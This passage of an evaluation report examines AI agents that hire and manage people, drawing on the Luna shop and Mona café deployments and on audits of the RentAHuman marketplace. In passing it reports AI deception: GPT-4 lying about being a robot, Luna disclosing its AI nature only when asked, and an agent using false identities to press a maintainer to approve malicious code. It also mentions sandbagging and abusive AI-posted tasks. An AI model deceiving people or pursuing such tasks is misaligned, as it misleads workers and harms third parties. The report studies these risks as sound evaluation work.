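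Evaluators can partly test for refusal or sandbagging by comparing a model's performance on different jobs. If a model runs the shop survey well but fails to brief anyone on a proxy task of the same size and structure, it probably has the skill and is not using it. The developer could not then count the failure as inability.

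## Field deployments in which AI agents recruited and managed people

None of these tests had an AI agent manage the same people for months. The best evidence on longer-term management comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that has AI agents run real businesses and publishes what goes wrong. Its best-known experiment is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 under an AI agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit.

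Luna relies on people for all physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves while Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. Luna supervises them through security cameras, email and a phone line.

### How Luna hired staff and ran the shop

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, and sometimes told applicants it was an AI system only if they asked. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. By the summer it had hired three people, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

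An AI agent can therefore fill ordinary shop jobs with strangers, at least when a company backs the offer. The guaranteed pay from Andon Labs probably made the jobs easier to accept. But when Luna looked for someone to paint the shopfront, it picked a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a website's location menu.

Soon after the launch, Luna had nobody to open the shop. SFist (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule staff for opening day. The Next Web says the failure came a day later, when Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking if someone could come in. In either version, Luna had no usable schedule for a job the shop needs done every day, which is a failure of decomposition. The email was a reasonable recovery, but it relied on staff who already knew the shop, and an AI agent that hires strangers for single visits might get no reply.

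In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, found a different gap in the plan when they tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a wired telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash or a card. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. Luna had not delegated sales to the employee, who could have completed this one in a minute, and it had made no arrangement for times when it was unavailable.

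The shop has lost money. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the early loss at around $13,000 and reported Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. The account held $100,000 in March and $61,186 five months later, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *TIME* report. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says the shop was "down $62k" after four months, a figure that is probably the remaining balance rather than the loss.

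A fall of $38,814 over five months is about $7,800 a month, close to the $7,500 monthly rent that The Hustle reports. The fall is a poor measure of delegation because Luna often reordered products that did not sell, and a shop with perfectly managed staff would lose money on those too. SFist adds that Andon Labs' founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative.

### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

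In July, Luna recommended dismissing an employee for repeated lateness. Andon Labs published an account in August and described the dismissal as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. The case is a useful test of checking because Luna had written down its standard in advance.

Under the staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports. Luna had written the handbook six days before hiring the worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises an article in *The Decoder* on Andon Labs' findings. The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one of them, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late.

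Only six shifts began on time, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. A written warning was therefore probably due before the worker was halfway through the shifts. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and did not comment on the other 11. If a formal record counts as detection, Luna detected 35% of the late arrivals.

That figure may overstate how much of the problem came from failing to detect lateness. The Hustle reports that Luna answered late staff with "no worries", so it had evidence of at least some of the lateness but did not apply its rule. The case also can't be used to estimate a false-rejection rate, because it covers one worker who was nearly always late.

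Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs stepped in. Combining the accounts, the sequence was roughly this:

1. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit".
2. Luna found the rule but proposed only a warning.
3. Someone at Andon Labs told Luna that people had already had several formal talks with the worker, without success.
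4. Luna went through the worker's whole history and recommended dismissal. It cited the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The proposal in the second step followed the handbook, which required a warning first, though it looks timid. Luna seems to have had no record of a warning. The Next Web reports instead that Luna itself had issued progressive warnings for months. That is less likely, because TechFeed and 凤凰网 both report that people told Luna about the earlier talks. If they are right, Luna lacked both its own rule and the record of what others had told the worker, and its judgement was reasonable once it had them.

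It is harder to tell how much of the final recommendation was Luna's, because asking whether someone is "really the right fit" suggests an answer. Language models that grade exams can become much harsher when a prompt asks for strictness. Andon Labs acknowledged in its post that this was a single event and that its staff had to remind Luna to act. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier. He is probably right, although no human manager ran the shop for comparison.

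A typical laboratory test of checking would miss this failure because the delegator receives the rules and the work at the same time. TechFeed reports Andon Labs' view that current AI agents follow direct instructions but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act unprompted. In a long shop survey, for example, the delegator might define a step correctly in the first week but in the sixth accept photographs that don't meet its definition. Evaluators could test for this by having a delegator set its acceptance rules on the first day, then planting a clear violation six weeks later without a reminder.

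Reports also differ on which model ran Luna. SFist named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch, while The Star and TechFeed named Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. Andon Labs probably changed the model in between, although The Next Web still named Sonnet 4.6 in August. Different models may therefore have handled the scheduling failure in April and the lateness case in July, so treating the two as one model's record could be misleading.

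### Other models facing the same decisions

To find out whether the dismissal was specific to Luna's model, Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four recommended dismissal every time and that more capable models did so more consistently. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which never recommended it. Andon Labs later added GPT-4o, a much older model with a reputation for flattering its users, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

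With only three runs per model, a model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one in eight chance of recommending it in every run. Even the difference between a model that chose dismissal in all three runs and one that chose it in none is not statistically significant (p = 0.1).

More seriously, every replay concerned the same unreliable worker, so a model that would dismiss anybody would look as decisive as one with good judgement. A second case would help, such as a usually punctual worker who was late three times in one month because of a bus strike.

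If LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) describes Andon Labs' research correctly, GLM 5.2 sided with employees in 63% of conflicts between staff and the business, and GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business in 74%. The percentages don't measure how often either model was right.

The models were more lenient when hiring. While looking for a replacement, Luna found an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent job changes. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring this person, and they treated the job changes as breadth of experience. When Andon Labs described the dismissed worker's conduct again, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays.

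Luna could not reach any of the referees. It gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. 17 of the 21 replays also ended in a recommendation to hire. Andon Labs then insisted on at least one reference, and the applicant did not get the job. In the shop survey, an agent would make the same mistake if it required a photograph of the doorway and then paid a worker who never sent one.

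A trial shift is also evidence, and for some qualities it is better than a reference, but it reveals little about punctuality. The dismissed worker was on time for 26% of shifts, so someone equally unreliable would have about a one in four chance of arriving on time for a single trial shift.

### The Stockholm café and Project Vend

Andon Labs also has an AI agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm. When the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened applications, held phone interviews and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026).

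Mona then planned work that the baristas could not do. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see.

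The baristas could correct Mona because, unlike unwitting workers, they knew what the eggs were for. Evaluators of a field deployment should record each such correction and who made it. Otherwise, the baristas' common sense will inflate Mona's score.

Both AI managers, Luna and Mona, were lenient. According to TechFeed, they approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals between them. The Hustle reports that Luna granted some days off even though the shop had to close. Luna also let someone work seven days a week, which may have broken California labour law. TechFeed says Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have been liable.

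The evidence for this leniency is stronger than for most of the anecdotes because it rests on 53 decisions. If the managers had even a 10% chance of refusing each request, they would have approved all 26 only about 6% of the time. That calculation treats the decisions as independent, a generous assumption because they came from a handful of staff in two shops.

The 27 late arrivals may include the dismissed worker's 17. If so, the other staff in both places were late only ten times in total, although neither manager issued a warning. This would match the pattern in online work, where a few workers do most of the shirking, and would mean that the other staff were punctual mostly of their own accord.

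The café and the shop grew out of Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius also relied on people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in various offices, whose AI agents could pay Andon Labs to help with orders and physical tasks such as restocking. By the time of the report, the machines had brought in more than $14,000 in sales.

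This was a very easy test of delegating paid work. Restocking is routine, and the people doing it worked for the company running the experiment, so they had little reason to cheat.

Progkids, a children's coding school, describes another easy case on its website, an Andon Labs trial with a freelancer. The freelancer reported clear communication and fast payment. The school says that having an AI coordinator changed almost nothing because the job was already quite self-contained. The account covers a single job in little detail, but it is consistent with the experiments in which models directed cooperative people well.

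Claudius did worse when people tried to take advantage of it. In the first phase, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, revised the instructions and added tools. Anthropic found that Claudius became much better at good-faith business, but The Next Web reports that it remained worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and imposters. An agent with that weakness may pay someone who only claims to have done the job, even if it deals well with honest workers.

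### Where the failures belong

Most of these failures fit one of the four stages, though placing some of them requires judgement. The table also includes an example from The Next Web, in which Luna could not reproduce its own moon-face logo, so the versions on the mural and the merchandise all differed slightly.

| Failure | Stage | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| No staff on shift around the opening | Decomposition | Luna emailed all the employees |
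| Nobody in the shop could take payment while Luna was offline | Decomposition | The sale took two weeks |
| Eggs for a café without a stove | Decomposition | The baristas objected |
| Different versions of the logo for different jobs | Instruction | The versions stayed different |
| Late arrivals without a warning | Checking | Andon Labs reminded Luna of its handbook |
| An applicant recommended without a reference | Checking, before the job began | Andon Labs made a reference compulsory |

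A failure that appears at one stage may have its cause elsewhere. The Next Web reported that Luna lost both the rota and the handbook, so a single weakness in memory may have harmed both decomposition and checking. Better memory might then raise both scores even if planning and judgement stayed the same.

The table contains no integration failures, but this is weak evidence that Luna and Mona integrate work well. A shop mostly needs each day's work done and has no final report in which contradictions between workers would show up. The table also contains little about instruction, perhaps because experienced shop staff know how to greet a customer without a written brief. A deployment that combined many people's work into one product, as the shop survey does, would be a much harder test of both instruction and integration.

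### What single cases can show

A single success can refute a claim that AI agents are unable to do something. Luna found, interviewed and selected people who then staffed a real shop, so a developer can no longer argue that current models are incapable of recruiting strangers for physical work. One failure is much weaker evidence of inability. Luna failed to enforce a lateness rule, for example, but did enforce it with two reminders.

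Those reminders make it hard to know how much of the management was Luna's. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna responded to a request for logs that separate human decisions from its own. It wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it meets broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainties. The Next Web reports that every consequential decision so far has followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true if most of Luna's daily decisions are minor. Luna's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but a complete log showing each human message next to the decision that followed would settle the question.

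Andon Labs employs the workers with guaranteed pay, and people review serious decisions, so a mistaken judgement by Luna harms them less than a false rejection harms someone on a marketplace. They also have less reason to fear or resist their manager. One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". There are too few staff for these reactions to show much about how people in general would respond.

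Andon Labs also chooses which incidents to publish, and failures such as exploding eggs attract more attention than routine correct orders. The published incidents may therefore understate how well Luna and Mona did their ordinary work, while the help they received makes their overall performance look better than it was. The published accounts do not show which bias is larger.

A comparison with human managers would be much more informative but also expensive. Ten shops losing money as fast as Andon Market would lose about $390,000 in five months. Evaluators could study the checking stage for far less by placing confederates in an existing AI-managed business and having them arrive late, or claim to be late for a good reason, on a schedule that only the evaluators know.

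## Audits of job listings on a marketplace for AI agents

Researchers have twice audited the listings on RentAHuman, a marketplace open to AI agents, since it launched in February 2026. Unlike Andon Labs' selection of incidents, the public listings include ordinary requests as well as strange ones. They preserve the text that workers saw before applying, so they are direct evidence about instructions, but they contain very little about what happened afterwards.

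### How RentAHuman works

A delegator can post a job in three ways. A person can fill in a form on the website, and a program can post through a REST API (an ordinary programming interface) with a key from the platform. An AI agent can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets it use hiring as a tool. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, an entry in a directory of programming interfaces, programs can also message applicants, book workers and pay by card or in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency.

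A typical job then goes through four steps, as RentAHuman describes them:

1. The delegator sets the task, the location and the proof it wants back.
2. People apply, and the delegator or its AI agent chooses one of them.
3. The worker does the task and sends the proof, which the delegator compares with the request.
4. If the delegator approves the work, it releases the payment from escrow, where the money has been waiting.

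Programs can also search the profiles and book somebody directly. A direct booking needs no public listing, so an audit of listings can miss it.

### Which listings came from AI agents

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. They sorted the listings by the prefix of the poster's account ID, because the prefix depends on how the account logs in. They infer that the platform's server assigns the prefix, so posters can't choose it.

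| Channel | Listings | Applications per 100 views | Share of places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 5.5 | 1.1% |
| REST API | 52 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 4.8 | 0.3% |

The two programmatic channels supplied 99 listings, or 32.7%. This figure does not measure the share posted by autonomous AI agents. It may include listings from people who wrote a short script that uses an API key or told an AI assistant exactly what to post, and it excludes listings from AI agents that operate a web browser, which would appear in the website row.

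Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. The median gap between consecutive programmatic posts was 4 minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for website posts. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three display names, including "Claude". Many titles were near-copies of each other. This is good evidence that software submitted many of the listings, but it doesn't show who decided what to ask for, because a person using a script to post 20 tasks from a spreadsheet would produce the same pattern.

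Other listings read more as if an AI agent had written them. An MCP account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. Another listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." A person could have written that as a joke, and there isn't enough information in the public record to rule that out.

Setting up an account may also involve a person. Open Skill Index's *RentAHuman*, a copy of the platform's instructions for AI agents, requires a linked human operator's account before an AI agent can post, but the setup notes in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* let the agent either register by itself or link to an operator. The rule may have changed between versions. A link to an operator wouldn't show whether that person read the listing before it was posted.

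Workers had even less information about who or what had posted a listing. In February, the platform's field for poster type was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 programmatic ones.

The platform's founder, Alexander Liteplo, has since told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, an October article in *El País*, that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents." He didn't specify how much the agents contribute, and someone who "uses" one might have it write the whole brief or only submit the listing. In one job that month, a worker stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," but the person behind the offer was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site.

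Because of this uncertainty, evaluators can't use RentAHuman's listings as a sample of AI-written instructions. To study how AI agents brief strangers, they would need the agents' own logs.

### Pay, applications and filled places

Advertised pay in February ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke listings of about a million dollars. The median was $25, and 37.5% of the listings offered less than $10. The shop survey's $8 is therefore low but not unusual. The median mixes fixed prices with hourly rates and reflects offers rather than actual payments.

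Delegators filled very few of the places they advertised. The 303 listings had 12,049 places between them, and a single listing could have hundreds. Website listings filled 1.1% of their places, about three times the rate for programmatic listings. The data don't show that AI agents are worse at hiring or that people avoid them. People who saw a programmatic listing applied almost as often as those who saw a website listing. Nine listings, mostly social-media campaigns, account for 194 of the 295 filled places that the paper reports, so one or two large campaigns on the website could have produced the whole difference in fill rates.

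The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its text gives 50,953 applications, but its breakdown by channel adds up to 29,953. The 295 filled places would be 2.4% of all places, but the breakdown gives 0.8%, or about 96 places. It is safest to conclude only that the fill rate was very low. A lack of applicants does not explain the low rate, because even the smaller total is about 2.5 applications per place.

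The fill rate is higher when counted by listing instead of by place. Of the 303 listings, 50 (17%) were at least partly filled: 39 with the status "assigned", 9 "partially filled" and 2 "completed" ones that show a filled place. More than half of the listings were still open, and the oldest was only about two weeks old.

The other 35 "completed" listings show no filled place. To see what a worker experiences, one of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that delegators are systematically collecting free work in this way. They may be right, but some of the delegators behind the 35 listings may instead have given up on the job or hired someone elsewhere, and one unpaid application is not enough to tell which explanation is more common.

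Reece Rogers, a *WIRED* reporter, also earned nothing in two days on the site that month, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He set his rate at $5 an hour and no AI agent contacted him, so he started applying for jobs. He never heard back about a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it. An AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. This is one reporter's experience in the site's first weeks, but it shows how one delegator treated an applicant in private, which neither audit could observe.

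*The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Artificial Studio of an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that every profile in a copy of the site's February data showed zero bookings. Whatever the true number was then, people had completed some paid jobs by October. Besides the Budapest sign-holder, Pérez Colomé describes someone who earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and filming it.

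### What workers have to prove

The second audit examined what a worker has to hand over or do so that the delegator can confirm the job is finished, which YeckehZaare calls *proof burden*. A listing's price doesn't show this burden, although a worker might reasonably want more money for a job that requires an identity document than for one that requires a short note.

YeckehZaare's searches on 31 May returned 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Many were not jobs. Futurism reported that within a week of the launch, people looking for remote work had begun to advertise themselves on the board meant for tasks. Removing these offers, promotional posts and anything else that requested no work left 779 listings. Two people independently coded each listing for 13 kinds of requirement, and a third settled their disagreements.

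| Requirement | Share of the 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written text | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Link | 29.7% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of the worker's own account on another service | 24.4% |
| Screenshot | 20.3% |
| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Public post | 15.8% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |
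| Receipt or other financial proof | 10.3% |
| Phone call or text message | 5.5% |

YeckehZaare also combined the requirements into a score from 0 to 5, and 56.2% of the listings scored 4 or 5. The score reflects YeckehZaare's own judgement of how much the requirements expose workers, and no workers helped to set it. It shouldn't be used to measure how well a delegator can check the work. For example, if the task is to find out whether a shop's doorway has a step, a photograph of the doorway helps the delegator check the answer, but an identity document doesn't. Yet asking for the document gives a listing a score of at least 4, while asking for the photograph gives it a minimum of only 2.

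YeckehZaare's program of hand-written rules found only about a tenth of the listings that asked for proof of identity, so evaluators repeating the count should not rely on keywords. A current language model would probably do much better, but the audit didn't test one.

### Listings with an AI label

By May, the platforms' data linked 72 of the 779 listings to an AI agent or bot, labelled 676 as human and labelled the remaining 31 as "other". YeckehZaare found that high scores were about equally common among the AI-labelled listings (58.3%) and the human-labelled ones (55.9%). However, three-quarters of the AI-labelled listings required action in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of the human-labelled ones, and 56.9% required a photograph, compared with 35.1%. Proof of location was rarer in the AI-labelled group.

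YeckehZaare then combined three requirements that seemed to distinguish the groups: physical action, proof of location and repeated monitoring. At least one of them appeared in 75.0% of the AI-labelled listings and 55.3% of the others. The difference is consistent with AI agents mostly hiring people for what software can't do, and depending more on evidence because they can't check the work in person. YeckehZaare rightly presents this only as a hypothesis.

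The comparison was chosen after the data had been examined, and a search through 13 requirements and their combinations will probably turn up some difference. The 72 listings also came from only 20 display names, one of which accounted for half of them. That name accounted for 25 of the 28 AI-labelled listings that required repeated work or evidence. When its listings were removed, repeated monitoring was less common in the AI-labelled group than in the human one, but the combined difference grew.

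The difference between AI-labelled and human-labelled listings depends heavily on the type of job. Research fieldwork made up 41.7% of the AI-labelled listings and 7.8% of the human-labelled ones, and all 30 AI-labelled fieldwork jobs met the combined measure. Of the other 42 AI-labelled listings, 24 (57%) did. When YeckehZaare excluded fieldwork and compared listings within each remaining category, the odds of meeting the measure were 1.9 times as high for the AI-labelled group, but the interval, from 0.8 to 4.3, includes no difference. Users who post fieldwork may simply like to use AI agents.

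The labels may be wrong, since users or the platform assign them and nobody can verify them from public data. In February, every programmatic listing carried the "human" label. If many still carried it in May, the human-labelled group would look more like the other group than it really was.

### What a listing reveals about the four stages

A listing is most useful for assessing how well a task is explained. One listing, posted through an API key in February, asked workers to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours, much as the shop survey might. Mehta and Deshkumar quote its request for "number dialed, call timestamp, and exact hours", so a worker would know what to send back.

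The instruction for submitting the answer was worse. The listing gave a web address beginning with 127.0.0.1, which on any computer means that same computer. A worker who opened it would have reached their own computer, and the poster would not have received the answer. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the address as a sign of automation, because it would work for software running on the poster's machine. The AI agents that briefed copies of themselves in 2023 without passing on the login details made a similar mistake.

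Evaluators can find faults like this by reading listings. They could also score a large sample for undefined terms, missing deliverables and unstated grounds for refusal, but neither audit did. Reading can't replace trials with workers, though, and a vague listing can still lead to good work if the delegator clarifies it in private messages.

The proof required in a listing also shows something about how the poster plans to check the work. The proof required in the phone listing is weak, since anybody can type a number and a time, and the hours may be on the institution's website. A recording of the call would be stronger evidence but could raise legal problems.

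The share of listings that ask for a photograph doesn't show how many delegators planned to check one, because YeckehZaare's coding doesn't separate proof from the work itself. In a $10 listing for a photograph of a glacier, for example, the photograph is the product, and the location data that the listing also requested is closer to a check. Another 13.1% of the May listings specified no proof or only a brief written acknowledgement. That could be careless, or sensible for a cheap task whose result the delegator can see for itself.

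The public pages don't show the proof submitted, the delegator's decision about it or whether the work was done properly, so they can't be used to calculate the detection rate or the false-rejection rate. A listing's status can't replace this information, because many "completed" listings had no worker. More than half of the 779 listings in May had the status "cancelled", which YeckehZaare rightly doesn't count as failed work, since a delegator may cancel because its plans changed.

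A false-rejection rate that counts only refusals would record no harm in the case of the researcher's unpaid Instagram follow, because the delegator never accepted the application and so never formally refused the work. Evaluators who use an open marketplace should therefore also count finished work from people the delegator never hired.

The other two stages mostly take place outside the listing. The seven tasks from "Cursor Agent" suggest that somebody had split up a larger job, but an auditor would need the goal and the full list of tasks to calculate coverage or judge whether the split was wasteful. Listings contain even less evidence about integration. Some included working addresses for automatic submission, which show where the answers were supposed to go but not whether the delegator noticed when two answers disagreed.

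## Whether workers and platforms notice suspicious requests

For a worker reading a listing, whether an AI system set the task and whether the task serves a harmful end are separate questions. One of the February listings in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* offered $60 an hour to pose as somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings. It came through RentAHuman's website, so a person probably posted it. Software had apparently posted another listing, which asked workers to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours. A worker who refused tasks only when an AI system set them would have turned down the phone call and taken the impersonation job.

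People can also recognise harm without knowing who is behind it, for instance by reading the code they are asked to approve. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that during UK government security tests in 2026, an AI agent created false identities and pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer rejected it.

### Recognising an AI delegator

RentAHuman's labels gave workers almost no help in identifying AI delegators in February, when 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all the programmatic ones. Workers can also mistake a person for an AI. The man in the Budapest square held a sign saying an AI had hired him, but an artist was behind the offer. Asking the delegator helps only if it answers honestly. GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker who asked whether it was a robot, and Luna told some applicants it was an AI system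 only when they asked.

The style of a listing is also weak evidence of who is in charge, because a person can post text that a chatbot wrote and an AI agent can post text that a person wrote. Evaluators should ask workers separately who wrote the instruction and who decides whether to accept the work, because a worker might get the first right and the second wrong.

A recognition score should be reported with a false-alarm rate, as a checking score should. Suppose workers say "AI" for 70% of the jobs that AI agents run and 50% of the jobs that people run. If AI agents run a third of all jobs, a worker who says "AI" is right only 41% of the time.

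Workers may not act differently when they recognise that an AI system is delegating to them. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, knowing about the AI system made little difference to performance. But the tasks were harmless, so the result doesn't show whether people would be more willing to question a troubling request from an AI system.

### When workers question or refuse a task

Mehta and Deshkumar give application counts for five of the listings they treat as abusive: 87, 79, 72, 35 and 8. The median for all 303 listings was 29. The listing with 87 applications offered $15 for creating accounts on other companies' services. It had 841 views, so it drew about 10 applications per 100 views, nearly twice the rate for website listings in general.

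Many people were evidently willing to apply for such work. But the counts don't give a refusal rate, because they don't show whether someone left the page in disgust or because they lived in the wrong country. Some applicants may not have read the listing closely, and others might have refused once they learned more. The researchers also chose which counts to report.

Higher pay can make workers both more suspicious of a task and more willing to accept it. Suppose a worker would give up $100 to avoid helping with something harmful, and believes that a task is harmful with probability q. The worker accepts if the gain from the job is more than 100q dollars. A visit that pays $8 and takes effort the worker values at $6 gains the worker $2, so the worker refuses once q exceeds 2%. If the same visit pays $40, the gain is $34 and the worker refuses only when q exceeds 34%. In the earlier example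 of a delegator with a hidden purpose, a $40 offer should raise the worker's estimate of q from 1% to about 9%, but the worker still accepts because 9% is below the 34% threshold.

A high acceptance rate is poor evidence that workers noticed nothing. Evaluators should ask workers what they suspected and record questions, refusals and reports separately. Reporting takes unpaid time, so a worker may refuse a task without reporting it.

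Trust in the delegator also matters. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of 207 American workers on Mechanical Turk, warns that spammers could obtain personal information or underpaid work by using its findings about what makes workers trust a requester. A test of whether workers notice harmful tasks should therefore give every delegator the same reputation, because a new account and an established one may otherwise get different results for the same request.

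Workers may be more alert to risks to themselves than to risks to others. Earlier research that YeckehZaare summarises found that workers weigh pay against privacy, trust and the risk of rejection, and may avoid tasks that track them. The RentAHuman listings don't clearly show this caution. Listings whose proof requirements exposed workers more had slightly fewer applications per place, but the association disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been public.

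JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, warns of harmful projects made up entirely of ordinary-looking errands. A low detection rate on such a project doesn't mean the workers were careless, because even a careful worker would have no warning sign to find. Evaluators can find the upper limit on detection by showing the same task to security specialists who have plenty of time. If the specialists can't distinguish it from a harmless task, ordinary workers shouldn't be expected to.

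When a listing does contain a warning sign, workers can pool their judgement. *Crowd Guilds* (2016) describes a system on the crowdsourcing platform Daemo that hides a task from everyone in a group once 3% of the group's workers reject it. The designers chose 3% arbitrarily and intended the system for underpaid tasks, but it could also hide suspicious ones.

Suppose 200 workers see each listing in a group, and six rejections remove it. If each worker independently rejects 5% of harmful listings and 1% of harmless ones, the group removes 94% of the harmful listings and 1.6% of the harmless ones. Workers who are very poor detectors individually can therefore screen listings well as a group. The method stops working when harmful and harmless listings look the same, because workers then reject both at the same rate.

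### Which listings counted as abuse

Platforms can also screen listings before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar examined how well simple rules would do this for the 303 listings. To identify the abusive ones, two coders independently read every listing, marked those relevant to security and sorted them into six categories.

| Category | Listings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for others | 8 | $13 |
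| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Artificial social-media activity | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups through referral links | 5 | $4 |

The coders agreed well on whether a listing was relevant to security, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This shows that they applied the same definition, but not that the listings were harmful.

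The reconnaissance category is the most doubtful. Seven of its 12 listings belonged to a series of phone-verification tasks aimed at a public library, and another asked for a photograph of a glacier. Somebody could misuse such information, but people also need it for ordinary reasons, such as finding out when a library opens. By this standard the shop survey would count as abuse too. Terac, another site that offers paid tasks, includes site inspections and mystery shopping among the task types in its *Opportunity Policy*, and RentAHuman itself suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront.

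Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that moderation appeared to be absent. Some of the account-creation listings stayed up for their full duration, and several problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge. This is good evidence that the site missed obvious cases, but the data excluded listings the site had hidden or deleted, so they can't show how many it caught.

### The seven screening rules

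Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven rules using keyword patterns and numerical thresholds, and applied them to the same 303 listings. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), of which they counted 51 as abuse and one as a false alarm. Two serious problems with the test undermine what would otherwise be an excellent result for such simple software.

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after the listings had been labeled. They say that this order prevented circularity, and it did mostly stop the rules from influencing the coders. But it also let them fit the rules to cases they had already identified. Every listing that the coders marked as abusive matches at least one rule, so the test recorded no missed cases, but we learn very little from this about how many the rules would miss next month. The labels weren't fully independent of the rules either, because the researchers re-examined two borderline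 listings that the rules had caught and then counted them as abuse.

To estimate the share of abusive listings that the rules miss, the researchers would have to stop changing the rules and test them on new listings, labelled by other people who had not seen the rules' output. If the rules caught all of 35 new abusive listings, this would support a detection rate of at least 92%, with 95% confidence. A harmful listing that both the rules and the labellers missed would still be counted as correctly passed.

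Keyword rules can do much worse when checked against independent labels. YeckehZaare's rules missed about nine in ten of the listings that asked for proof of identity. But those rules were designed to detect kinds of proof, which may be harder or easier to detect than abuse.

The counts are also inconsistent. The six categories contain 35 listings, yet the rules supposedly found 51 abusive ones. The coders put two listings into two categories each, so there may be only 33 distinct listings. The rule for listings that offer many places at low pay alone accounts for 34 true positives. But the four impersonation listings and the one about login codes had just one place each, so at most 30 of the 35 could have matched that rule.

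Mehta and Deshkumar didn't count obvious test and spam listings as false alarms, so they may have counted some of them as abuse. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did. If only 35 of the 52 flagged listings were abusive, the other 17 were false alarms. About a third of the flags would then be wrong, and the false-alarm rate would be 17 out of 268 harmless listings, or 6.3%, instead of less than 0.5%.

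### What a flag is worth

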